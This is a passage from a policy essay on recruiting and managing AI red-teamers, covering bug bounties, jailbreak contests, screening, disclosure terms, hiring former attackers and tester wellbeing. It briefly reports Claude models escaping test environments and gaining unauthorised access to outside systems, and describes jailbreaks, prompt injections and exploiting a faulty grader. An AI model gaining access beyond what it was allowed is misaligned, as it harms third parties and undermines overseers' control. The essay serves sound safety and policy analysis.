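Anthropic's ethics score could have identified some unsuitable applicants with almost no effort. Someone who boasted of selling jailbreaks or promised to publish everything they found would presumably have scored badly.

But an applicant who plans to cheat knows what the company wants to read, and can ask a chatbot to write it. A good answer shows, at most, that the applicant knows what responsible conduct looks like.

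Using a language model as judge created another problem, because many applicants specialised in getting language models to do what they wanted. An applicant who manipulated the score would have shown great skill but poor ethics, and might still have received full marks for both skill and ethics.

The bounty offers a rough check on how well applicants' written answers predict their behaviour. Claude scored applicants for effort, and Anthropic also considered how much time they had, yet 222 of the 405 people it invited never became active. The scores may still have been of some use, since the rejected applicants might have done even less. But if a company can't tell from a form who will send 15 messages, it should not expect the form to show who will keep a secret.

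Anthropic could check its skill and effort scores against what each tester went on to do. The ethics scores are harder to check, because a tester who finds a jailbreak and doesn't report it looks much like one who found nothing. The company could plant a few known flaws in the test system and see who reports them. Honest testers sometimes forget to report a flaw or don't notice they have found one, so one missed report should not count for much. But if the logs show that someone exploited five planted flaws and reported none, the company has a good reason to withdraw their access.

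Weak screening was tolerable in Anthropic's first bounty because the testers had little access. They attacked a model that the public could already use, and Anthropic had chosen questions whose answers would not be hazardous in themselves. A dishonest tester could learn how the filters worked and practise against them, but could not take an unreleased model or read about other people's findings. The same screening would be a poor basis for giving someone access to unreleased models or other testers' findings.

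### What companies offer in late 2026

OpenAI's largest rewards are for flaws in its software. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the company more than quadrupled, on average, the midpoints of its reward ranges for all but minor flaws. A five-tier loyalty scheme pays larger bonuses at higher tiers, and short campaigns have separate money for testing new features. The loyalty scheme should help keep experienced bug hunters, and such hunters found many of the most valuable flaws when Google raised its rewards.

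Jailbreaks do not earn these sums. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a separate public bounty for AI safety, covering prompt injections and harmful actions by its agents. Quinn puts the top reward at $7,500. That programme also excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI pays for in private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological weapons.

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked experienced researchers to beat a ten-level challenge with one jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the challenge to five questions and offered $25,000 to the first person to answer them all. It invited people from a list of vetted testers and considered new applicants. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000. The application asks for a name, an affiliation and a summary of experience, and everyone accepted signs a non-disclosure agreement.

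*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares these terms with those of Anthropic and Google. It reports that Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that gets answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Google pays up to $20,000 for flaws in its AI products but nothing for jailbreaks.

| Programme | Main findings it pays for | Top reward | Jailbreaks |
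|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Software vulnerabilities | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | No |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Prompt injections, harmful actions by agents | $7,500 | No |
| OpenAI biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Yes, by application |
| Anthropic biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks | $35,000 | Yes, by application or invitation |
| Google AI bounty | Leaks of private data, harmful actions by AI products | $20,000 | No |

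Gray Swan's Arena can also lead to paid work. Kahn reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 contest that opened in October. The public contests use models with their safeguards on. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI companies, sometimes on models without safeguards. These are for people it has vetted and who have signed non-disclosure agreements. Beginners can practise on easier challenges and earn certificates, and the company invites some of the best performers to work on tests for its clients.

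This system finds people whom an application form would miss. The top performer in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. OpenAI's biology bounty, which asks for experience and an affiliation, might have rejected that lawyer. But Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the pool of capable and willing testers has shrunk, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did. He still thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience.

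Specialist firms offer more continuity than a contest and often need more access. Irregular, which three leading AI companies have hired, also recommends ways to prevent the misuse it finds, according to The Information. Abdullahi reports in *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* that OpenAI has hired the security firm SpecterOps to continuously attack its corporate, cloud and production systems. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that researchers from another firm, Cathedral, would use OpenAI's models to test the company's defences alongside its own teams.

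A client that hires such a firm relies on the firm's judgement of its staff. An AI company that refuses to recruit former attackers might therefore unknowingly have one testing its systems, unless the contract requires the firm to name its testers. The client also depends on the firm's precautions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Claude models reached the internet from or through external test environments and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

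Some outsiders get access to models that the public cannot use. In June 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of trusted partners Mythos 5 for defensive security work. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public that month, but has fewer safeguards. Anthropic also promised US government evaluators early access to important new models and their safeguards (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). These arrangements favour established organisations, so a talented hobbyist has little chance of joining them except through an employer.

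### Controls on a tester, step by step

An AI company that wants help from a jailbreaker whose account it once closed should first offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to close the tester's new account for sending the requests that the company wants to test. Without that promise, a cautious person would stop before finding anything serious, so a safe harbour should increase the number of findings. The main drawback is that criminals may claim to be testers, but the company can limit the promise to a registered account and a written list of targets. OpenAI's announcement of its safety bounty sets out what the company will pay for but doesn't include a safe harbour.

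The company may then check the tester's identity. Knowing a legal name makes a confidentiality agreement easier to enforce and stops someone the company has expelled from returning under a new pseudonym. It does not show the person is honest, since Williams's employer knew who he was. Identity checks also drive away people who work under pseudonyms. Pliny and John V, for instance, had their voices altered for the Latent Space interview. A bounty platform could hold the tester's real name and give it to the company only after a serious breach.

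Access to a restricted model may require further checks. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A company that wants foreign testers on such a model would do better to complete these checks before testing begins.

With staged access, the tester starts on the public product and moves to a restricted model only after a period of good work. This keeps strangers away from unreleased models and gives the company some evidence of how the person behaves. However, it takes time, and a company may have only a few weeks before a launch. A newcomer who spends those weeks on the old model will not find flaws in the new one. Gray Swan and Anthropic reduce the delay by keeping a pool of people who have already been through the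 early stages. Staged access gives little protection against someone who intends to steal and is willing to behave well until they can reach something valuable.

Logging prevents some kinds of cheating. Anthropic's testers had to include the identifiers of their messages with each report, so the company could confirm that Claude had given the answers. A company can also search the logs for successful attacks that a tester never reported. But testers who dislike being watched may develop their methods on another model and try only the finished attack on the company's, so the company learns nothing from the failed attempts. Someone also has to read the logs soon enough to act on them.

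Rules on hazardous outputs keep testers from getting dangerous information through the test. Anthropic did this by choosing harmless questions and by telling testers which answers had passed without explaining what was missing from the others. These rules make the results less accurate, because harmless questions are only substitutes for dangerous ones and a machine does most of the grading. In the public challenge, the grading model refused to assess about 10% of the submissions on one question. Anthropic later found that rerunning the grader with better settings would have changed 0.26% of all verdicts.

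Disclosure terms set out when testers may discuss their work. OpenAI's nondisclosure agreement for the GPT-5.5 biology bounty covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. This gives the company time to fix weaknesses, but it also keeps the findings from other companies whose models may have the same ones. People who believe in publishing will refuse to sign, though probably fewer would refuse if the agreement expired after the fix or after a fixed period. Secrecy can also fail when a bounty platform handles the reports, as it did when a HackerOne employee copied customers' reports.

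Companies also need to agree on how serious a finding is before they alarm anyone. The June order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic maintains that weaker models could do the same. It had an obvious interest in playing the finding down, but government researchers agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls after 18 days.

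Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily other people could obtain it. Anthropic has also opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks involving cyberattacks and is setting up a team to monitor important reports around the clock. A public scale would also help testers judge in advance which findings a company was likely to take seriously.

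### Complaints about AI safety bounties, and the replies

Critics complain most about what the bounties exclude. At launch, OpenAI's original bounty excluded model safety problems because they were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. Models are harder to patch than ordinary software, but a company can still use a jailbreak report. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. OpenAI's biology bounty suggests that the company is now willing to reward jailbreaks but wants to choose which ones.

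Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic's first bounty set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a method that got answers to only some of the ten questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic did pay for partial success, based on the number of questions answered. Willison's point applies better to how Anthropic presented the results, because "no universal jailbreak" is compatible with nine reports that each contained answers to more than six of the questions in at least half the detail.

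OpenAI's public safety bounty requires a prompt injection to work at least 50% of the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* calls this far too demanding. An attack that works on 10% of independent attempts would fall well short of the threshold, but someone who tried it on ten users' agents would have about a 65% chance of hijacking at least one. OpenAI's motive is reasonable, since its staff can't investigate every fluke. The post also notes that the detailed rules leave room for less reliable attacks with serious effects. A better rule would require a minimum number of successes in a stated number of attempts and base the reward on the harm.

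The same post criticises the pay. It reports that OpenAI's safety programme had rewarded only six flaws and that the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The best guess in the post is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but it also suggests that too few people knew about the programme or that OpenAI was interpreting the rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because OpenAI does not publish what it has accepted and rejected.

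Large prizes can be worth less to testers than they look. A tester who wants to average $100 an hour and expects to spend 40 hours on the biology bounty needs at least an 8% chance of winning the $50,000. Few people could expect those odds against a well-defended model. A company that wants the best testers to keep trying could pay a modest fee for documented attempts and keep the large prize for success. Some people would make lazy attempts to collect the fee, but the company could identify most of them from the logs.

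Companies have a good reason to keep successful attacks secret, but not everything about a bounty. Anthropic published how many reports its first programme received, how many it excluded and why, and how much it paid, without helping anyone build a weapon. If OpenAI did the same, testers could better judge whether a private programme was worth their time.

Another complaint is that invitation-only programmes keep out people with no track record. Anthropic said it limited numbers in its May 2025 round so that it could give testers prompt feedback. The public challenge showed that automatic grading makes it easier to give such feedback to more people. The post proposes a test environment with nothing sensitive in it, where newcomers could demonstrate their methods before applying. Gray Swan's beginner challenges already do much of this.

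Companies can more easily justify banning unsanctioned testers as a safety measure than as a way to find flaws. They can't always tell a hobbyist who asks for weapons advice from someone who intends to use it, so they have reason to close both accounts. But a determined jailbreaker can often open another account, and the company may then no longer know whose attempts it is seeing. OpenAI's safety bounty pays for ways of evading its bans, so a banned user who returned could break the rules and find a flaw that qualifies for a reward.

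Since May 2025, Anthropic has accepted reports of universal jailbreaks for biological weapons that people find on social media and other public sites. This lets it learn from unsanctioned work without approving of it. A company could go further and let banned users apply for a monitored test account on the public product. This would add little risk, because many of them could reach the same product with a new email address, and the company would see every attempt they made.

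## What is fair to recruits, rule-keepers and the public

Giving a banned user a test account may seem unfair even if it is safe. People who obeyed the terms of service get no more than someone who ignored several warnings, and beginners may decide that warnings don't matter. Recruits have complaints too, because contests pay most entrants nothing and some of the work is distressing.

### Whether job offers encourage attacks

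Spafford and Ranum feared that hiring hackers would tempt other people to copy them. The prospect of a job raises the expected benefit of an attack. Someone with a free month might choose between attacking systems without permission and entering permitted contests. Let *q* be the chance that the attacks lead to a job offer, *r* the chance that the contests do, *J* how much more the job is worth than whatever the person would do otherwise, *p* the chance of punishment for the attacks, and *F* the loss from that punishment. Ignoring any enjoyment, the expected benefit of the attacks exceeds that of the contests by (*q* − *r*)*J* − *pF*.

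Employers influence how much attackers gain over people who keep the rules. A company that hires someone because their jailbreak went viral makes attacks more rewarding. Hiring a former attacker for doing well in an open contest doesn't have this effect, provided the company would have made the same offer to a rule-keeper with the same result.

Suppose the job is worth an extra $60,000, and a month of public jailbreaking gives a 3% chance of getting it, compared with 2% for a month of contests. The jailbreaking is then worth $600 more. If the jailbreaker has a 50% chance of being banned and a new account costs $20, the expected punishment is only $10. Someone who breaks into a hotel chain's computers might face a 10% chance of a punishment that costs them $200,000, an expected loss of $20,000, so a slightly better chance of a job would make little difference. The argument is therefore stronger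 for jailbreaking than for the crimes Spafford and Ranum had in mind, although the jailbreaking that such hiring encourages usually does less harm.

Some people attack systems in order to be hired. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Hungarian Citizen Sentenced in Maryland to 30 Months in Prison* describes how Attila Nemeth got into the computers of the hotel company Marriott through an infected email attachment. In November 2010 he threatened to publish confidential documents unless Marriott gave him a job maintaining those computers. A Secret Service agent posed as a Marriott employee and invited him to an interview. Nemeth emailed a copy of his passport, flew to Washington and demonstrated how he had got in. Marriott had more than 100 employees search its network for damage, and the incident cost the company about $1 million.

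Nicholas Kloster of Kansas City admitted entering a restricted area of a nonprofit's premises in May 2024 and recklessly damaging a computer there, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *KC Man Pleads Guilty for Computer Hacking*. CyberInsider's *Kansas City man indicted for hacking nonprofit and health club systems* reports that prosecutors also accused him of breaking into a gym's computer system a month earlier, then emailing one of the owners about the breach with his résumé attached. SecurityWeek's *Man Who Hacked Organizations to Advertise Security Services Pleads Guilty* adds that he cut his own gym membership fee to $1, and calls the attacks bold but unsophisticated.

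Neither man seems to have got any work this way. Nemeth relied on a threat, which he could have tried even if no company had ever hired a reformed hacker. Kloster's case is closer to what Spafford feared, because he allegedly sent an email offering a break-in as a sample of his work. But nothing in these accounts suggests that either man was copying a hacker who had been hired. Court records also leave out people who got work this way, since a company that hires an intruder has little reason to call the police.

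There is even less evidence about jailbreakers. Inie and colleagues' interviewees mostly jailbroke models out of curiosity and for fun, but the interviews took place in the winter of 2022–23, when there were hardly any jobs to aim for. Pliny told Latent Space that getting wealthy "was never the goal" and hinted at having turned down tempting offers. Still, a beginner who looks at Pliny's career will notice that the contracts came after the public jailbreaks.

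Companies that pay only for permitted work still create an incentive for unpermitted work if they use it to choose whom to pay. Anthropic and OpenAI ask for jailbreaking experience on their application forms, which gives applicants a reason to get some wherever they can. A company could accept only contest results, bounty reports and its own trial tasks as evidence of skill. People could still practise without permission and apply what they learned to the trial tasks, but they would gain little from doing so as long as anyone can practise legally.

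A policy of never hiring attackers is hard to keep. Before any attack, a company wants people to believe it will follow the policy. When an unusually good attacker appears, it wants to make an exception, and each exception makes its next announcement less believable. A company can avoid this problem by promising only to ignore fame when it hires, because it will have less reason to regret that promise later.

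### What rule-keepers can fairly ask for

Tom, a reader of Schneier's blog who had paid for his training, thought that a company that hires a criminal takes work away from someone like him. Any hire takes work away from the other candidates, but Tom's complaint is stronger if the criminal got the job by practising in ways that Tom had refused to.

People who kept the rules were at a disadvantage in AI red teaming in 2023, when a beginner had few places to attack a strong model with permission. The disadvantage is much smaller now that Gray Swan runs practice challenges for anyone. Employers can reduce it further by giving all candidates the same number of hours to attack a system that none of them has seen. A rule-keeper who loses such a test has lost to a better tester and can't fairly ask for the job as a reward for good behaviour. Good behaviour should still decide between two candidates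 with similar results, especially where the job involves confidential information.

### Second chances

Nicole van der Meulen, an analyst at the European police agency Europol, told ZDNet that employers who never hire anyone who has committed an offence are "basically giving them a life sentence". Rik Ferguson agreed that everyone deserves a second chance, but pointed out that a network administrator could do a lot of damage by abusing the trust that comes with the job. Schneier argued that society also suffers when people who have served their sentences can't find work.

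A lifelong ban also weakens the incentive to reform, because a hacker who can never work legally in security gains less by giving up crime. A ban meant to discourage first offences may therefore encourage reoffending. Young offenders have the best claim to leniency. Paul Hoare of Britain's National Crime Agency told ZDNet that some young people who drift into computer crime don't know it is criminal.

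A right to earn a living doesn't entitle someone to a particular job. An AI company can keep a convicted hacker away from its unfixed flaws without punishing them for life, as long as they can still test public products or work elsewhere. The objection that this is a lifelong punishment becomes serious when every security employer applies the same rule.

The risk of a second chance also often falls on someone other than the person who grants it. Barry Minkow's church gave him a second chance, and a widower lost $75,000. If a red-team recruit leaked a universal jailbreak, the victims might be strangers who had never heard of the company. A company has less right to risk other people's safety than its own money, which is a reason to begin a second chance with work on the public product.

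Legal protection for people with convictions differs by country. In the United States, the Fair Chance to Compete for Jobs Act of 2019 generally stops federal agencies, and contractors hiring for federal work, from asking about criminal history before making a conditional offer. Many states and cities have similar rules for private employers. A blanket ban on hiring people with convictions can also break federal discrimination law if it disproportionately excludes some racial groups and the employer cannot show that the job requires it.

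In Britain, the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974 makes most convictions "spent" after a period that depends on the sentence. Employers must then ignore them, except for certain sensitive jobs. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation lets employers process data on convictions only where EU or national law authorises it, so what they may ask depends on the country.

These rules concern criminal records, which most jailbreakers don't have. A British employer may have to disregard an old hacking conviction, but no equivalent rule covers bans that an AI company imposed itself. A ban could therefore hurt a hobbyist's chances of being hired for longer than a hacking conviction would. Companies could fix this by letting bans lapse after a couple of years, at least for recruitment, unless the user had caused harm.

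Another approach is to reach people before they have a record. Hoare said his agency tries to divert talented young people towards careers in security, though he gave ZDNet no figures on how well this works. Such schemes are easy to overrate, because young people who accept help are probably more willing to change than those who refuse it. A fair evaluation would offer places to a random selection of those who qualify, then compare the later offences of everyone offered a place with those of the rest. Rule-keepers may resent free training for offenders, and the simplest answer is to offer them the same training.

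### Which jailbreaks should count against an applicant

Jailbreaking a chatbot without permission breaks the company's terms of service, but that alone is a minor wrong, especially when the terms are as vague as OpenAI's were. Someone who experiments in their own account and keeps the results private harms nobody else. An employer should not hold such experiments against an applicant unless the applicant continued after a specific warning.

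Publishing a working jailbreak is more serious because other people can use it. How serious it is depends on what the jailbreak unlocks. In its post on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says its filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets answers only to requests inside that margin, while more serious ones unlock dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's draft severity scale also gives a higher score to a technique that people can easily find, so posting a jailbreak raises its severity.

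Publishers reply that companies would otherwise be the only judges of their own safeguards. This is a good argument, as a dispute over Fable 5 showed. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Pliny claimed to have got past the model's safeguards soon after its launch in June 2026, and published what Pliny said were its hidden instructions. Anthropic did not confirm that the instructions were genuine, and said the posted examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safety systems.

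Anthropic and Pliny both had reputations to protect, and either side's account raises a concern about Pliny as an applicant. If Anthropic was right, Pliny's claim was exaggerated, though the posts probably did little harm. If Pliny was right, the public learned something important about a new model, but so did criminals. An independent body such as CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, could check such a claim privately and announce whether it held up. If it did, the public would learn that the safeguards had failed without learning how.

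An employer could draw the line in a similar place. Announcing that a jailbreak exists should not count against an applicant, nor should publishing a minor one. Publishing the full method for a harmful jailbreak should count against them if they gave the company no chance to fix the flaw. If they reported it and the company did nothing for months, the company deserves some of the blame. A safe harbour makes this standard fairer, because nobody should have to risk a ban to report a flaw responsibly.

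Employers should weigh using a jailbreak to hurt people, or selling it to those who will, far more heavily than breaking terms of service or publishing a jailbreak. Trim sold jailbroken access to Claude to an audience of criminals, and it should not matter to an employer whether a court has convicted him or whether he ever wrote about it in public. This ranking matters in practice because companies can easily find the least serious offence, breaking the terms of service, in their own logs, but must investigate to find out who sold a jailbreak.

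### Why Pliny turned down Anthropic's challenge

Pliny initially took part in Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025. Pliny told Latent Space that Twitter followers had called for an attempt, and that a modified older jailbreak got through about four of the eight levels. The website then failed to show a new question. Pliny resubmitted the old answer, and the automatic judge kept accepting it until the final message appeared. Pliny posted a video and explained what had happened.

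By Pliny's account, Anthropic replied that it had fixed a fault in the interface, that its servers showed no winner yet, and that people were welcome to keep trying. Pliny was back at the first level and asked what there was to gain by starting again. There were no prizes at that point. Pliny then demanded that Anthropic publish the data it was collecting for free from the community, and refused to continue unless it did. Anthropic added prize money but did not agree to release the data, and Pliny did not take part in the rest.

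Anthropic was right not to count the run as a win, because nobody had answered the last four questions and Pliny agreed that a fault had caused the result. Jan Leike, an Anthropic researcher, asked for one jailbreak that worked on all eight levels. The podcast's host thought this changed the goal unfairly, but that charge is weak because Anthropic had set the same kind of goal in its bounty the year before. Pliny also complained that the automatic judge made many mistakes. It had faults, but Anthropic's later check would have changed very few of its verdicts.

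The disagreement about the data is harder to settle. The entrants' attempts could help other companies test their filters and help beginners learn, but they also included at least one universal jailbreak and answers to questions about chemical weapons. A company that released everything at once would help people attack any model with similar weaknesses.

Pliny told Latent Space that the release "can be on delay", so the two sides may be closer than their quarrel suggests. Anthropic could publish the failed attempts first and the successful ones after it had repaired the filters and warned other developers, leaving out the model's answers. Pliny helped run part of HackAPrompt, the public jailbreaking contest, on the sole condition that the organisers publish the data. They did, though the subject was less dangerous.

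Pliny's collective has also been less rigid about this than its motto of radical transparency implies. John V said some clients lose interest when the group asks to publish data from a test. But the group accepts secrecy if it would otherwise have no access to the newest technology. "We're open source up until we can't be," he said. A company that wants to hire such people can therefore negotiate, although it should expect them to ask for a publication date.

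Testers who publish everything help the public, but they also help companies that never pay them. John V said that several AI security start-ups build their products with material copied from Pliny's Discord server, which has about 40,000 members.

The public needs to know more than companies usually tell it, though less than Pliny wants. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that it is unclear how many of the problems found by red teams have been fixed. Companies could publish that number without publishing any attacks.

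Testers may also learn of a danger that the company is ignoring. Gillespie and colleagues note that employees who raise concerns in public may breach a confidentiality agreement. A large company has more freedom to raise concerns. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials one night to share its jailbreak report. The government restricted the model the next day.

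An individual tester under a strict agreement could not safely have made that call. A fair agreement would let testers report a serious danger to a government testing institute. The report should go to technical staff first, because in the Fable 5 case customers lost access to the model for more than two weeks over a finding that Anthropic considered minor.

### Working for prizes

Contest organisers can buy a great deal of work cheaply. The prizes in Gray Swan's 2025 contest and in its later, smaller one came to less than $100 per entrant, or about 10 cents per attempt in the first and 15 cents in the second. Even if the later contest had paid the same amount for every attempt, the 50 busiest entrants would have averaged only about $700 for three weeks' work.

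Nobody has to enter a prize contest, and many people do it for enjoyment or to build a record that leads to paid work. A contest with a published prize list is also more honest than a job that turns out to pay badly. But losing entrants produce something valuable too, which weakens this defence. When Anthropic reports how many hours people spent attacking its filters, most of those hours come from people who won nothing, and their failed attacks are the evidence that the filters work.

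Gillespie and colleagues describe a similar arrangement with outside experts, whom companies sometimes compensate with "clout, API credits, job opportunities, or bragging rights". Their essay draws on the history of content moderation, not a survey of red teamers, so it cannot show how common this is. Well-paid professionals may not mind. The arrangement is worse for members of minorities whom a company asks to test for prejudice against them. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* warns that the company may take a community's knowledge without protecting or crediting the people who supplied it.

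Pliny's demand for the data was in effect a demand that everyone who took part should get something. A share of the data doesn't provide an income, though, so a modest fee for documented attempts would help more. Organisers could also publish how many past entrants won money and how long they worked, so that people could judge whether a contest was a hobby or poorly paid work.

Prize-only work is least fair to people who have no alternative. A company that pays former attackers through bounties but never employs them protects itself, but it leaves them without a salary, sick pay or, in the United States, an employer's health insurance. Someone who has done good work on these terms for several years has a reasonable claim to be considered for a contract.

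### The emotional toll

Testers who succeed must often read what the model produced, which may describe torture or child abuse. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that this work can do more damage than content moderation, because the tester has to play the abuser and coax the material out. "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work," wrote one tester quoted by Gillespie and colleagues.

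Knowing that they are talking to a machine may not fully protect testers from stress. Pendse and colleagues cite an experiment in which Slater and colleagues asked people to give electric shocks to a virtual woman whenever she got an answer wrong. Participants showed physical signs of stress although they knew she was not real. The signs were weaker but still present when they could communicate with her only by text. A laboratory session can't show how months of such work would affect testers, and most jailbreaks involve nothing so upsetting.

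In a study by Zhang and colleagues, summarised by Pendse and colleagues, the better people were at red teaming, the worse they felt about themselves. Some reported nightmares, intrusive thoughts and guilt. If this holds generally, a company that recruits exceptional attackers is recruiting the people the work is most likely to hurt. However, the crowdworkers in Ganguli and colleagues' study mostly felt positive about their tasks, perhaps because they were hardier or saw milder material.

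There is still too little research to say how common lasting harm is. Pendse and colleagues did not survey red teamers, and borrowed most of their proposals from other occupations. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) used clinical interviews to assess content moderators, and mentions red teaming only as work its findings might apply to. It recommends following workers from the day they start until they leave, which would help separate harm caused by the job from distress they already had.

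Managers can also divide this heavy burden unfairly. One tester interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of how organisations run red teams, described a team that checked for AI-generated pornography. Men who disliked the work moved to other tasks or left, and managers gradually gave it to women, whom they considered more stable and less likely to quit. This is one person's account of one team, but it shows how a company can shift unpleasant work from people who complain to people who cope with it.

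Some protections are easy to provide. Pendse and colleagues suggest that testers use a separate account or chat application for the role, which they can leave behind at the end of the day, and that managers vary the subjects each person covers. They also report that content moderators who talked to colleagues had lower distress, while those who used mental health services did not. The services may still help, since people in worse distress may be more likely to seek them. The finding about colleagues suggests that confidentiality agreements should leave testers free to discuss how the work affects them. Pendse and colleagues think many agreements may already allow this, but a tester who is unsure will probably stay silent.

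Bounty hunters and contest entrants often have no colleagues to talk to and no employer to pay for help. A hobbyist can at least stop when a subject becomes unbearable, but a contractor who stops may lose the contract. Companies should therefore tell applicants what material they would have to produce and let them refuse particular subjects without losing other work.

Automation could spare people much of this work, but Pendse and colleagues expect it to leave human testers with the stranger and more disturbing cases that programs handle badly. A tester who now sees one horrifying answer among a hundred dull ones might spend the whole day on horrifying ones. A company that hires fewer testers for this work should also reduce the hours each of them spends on it.
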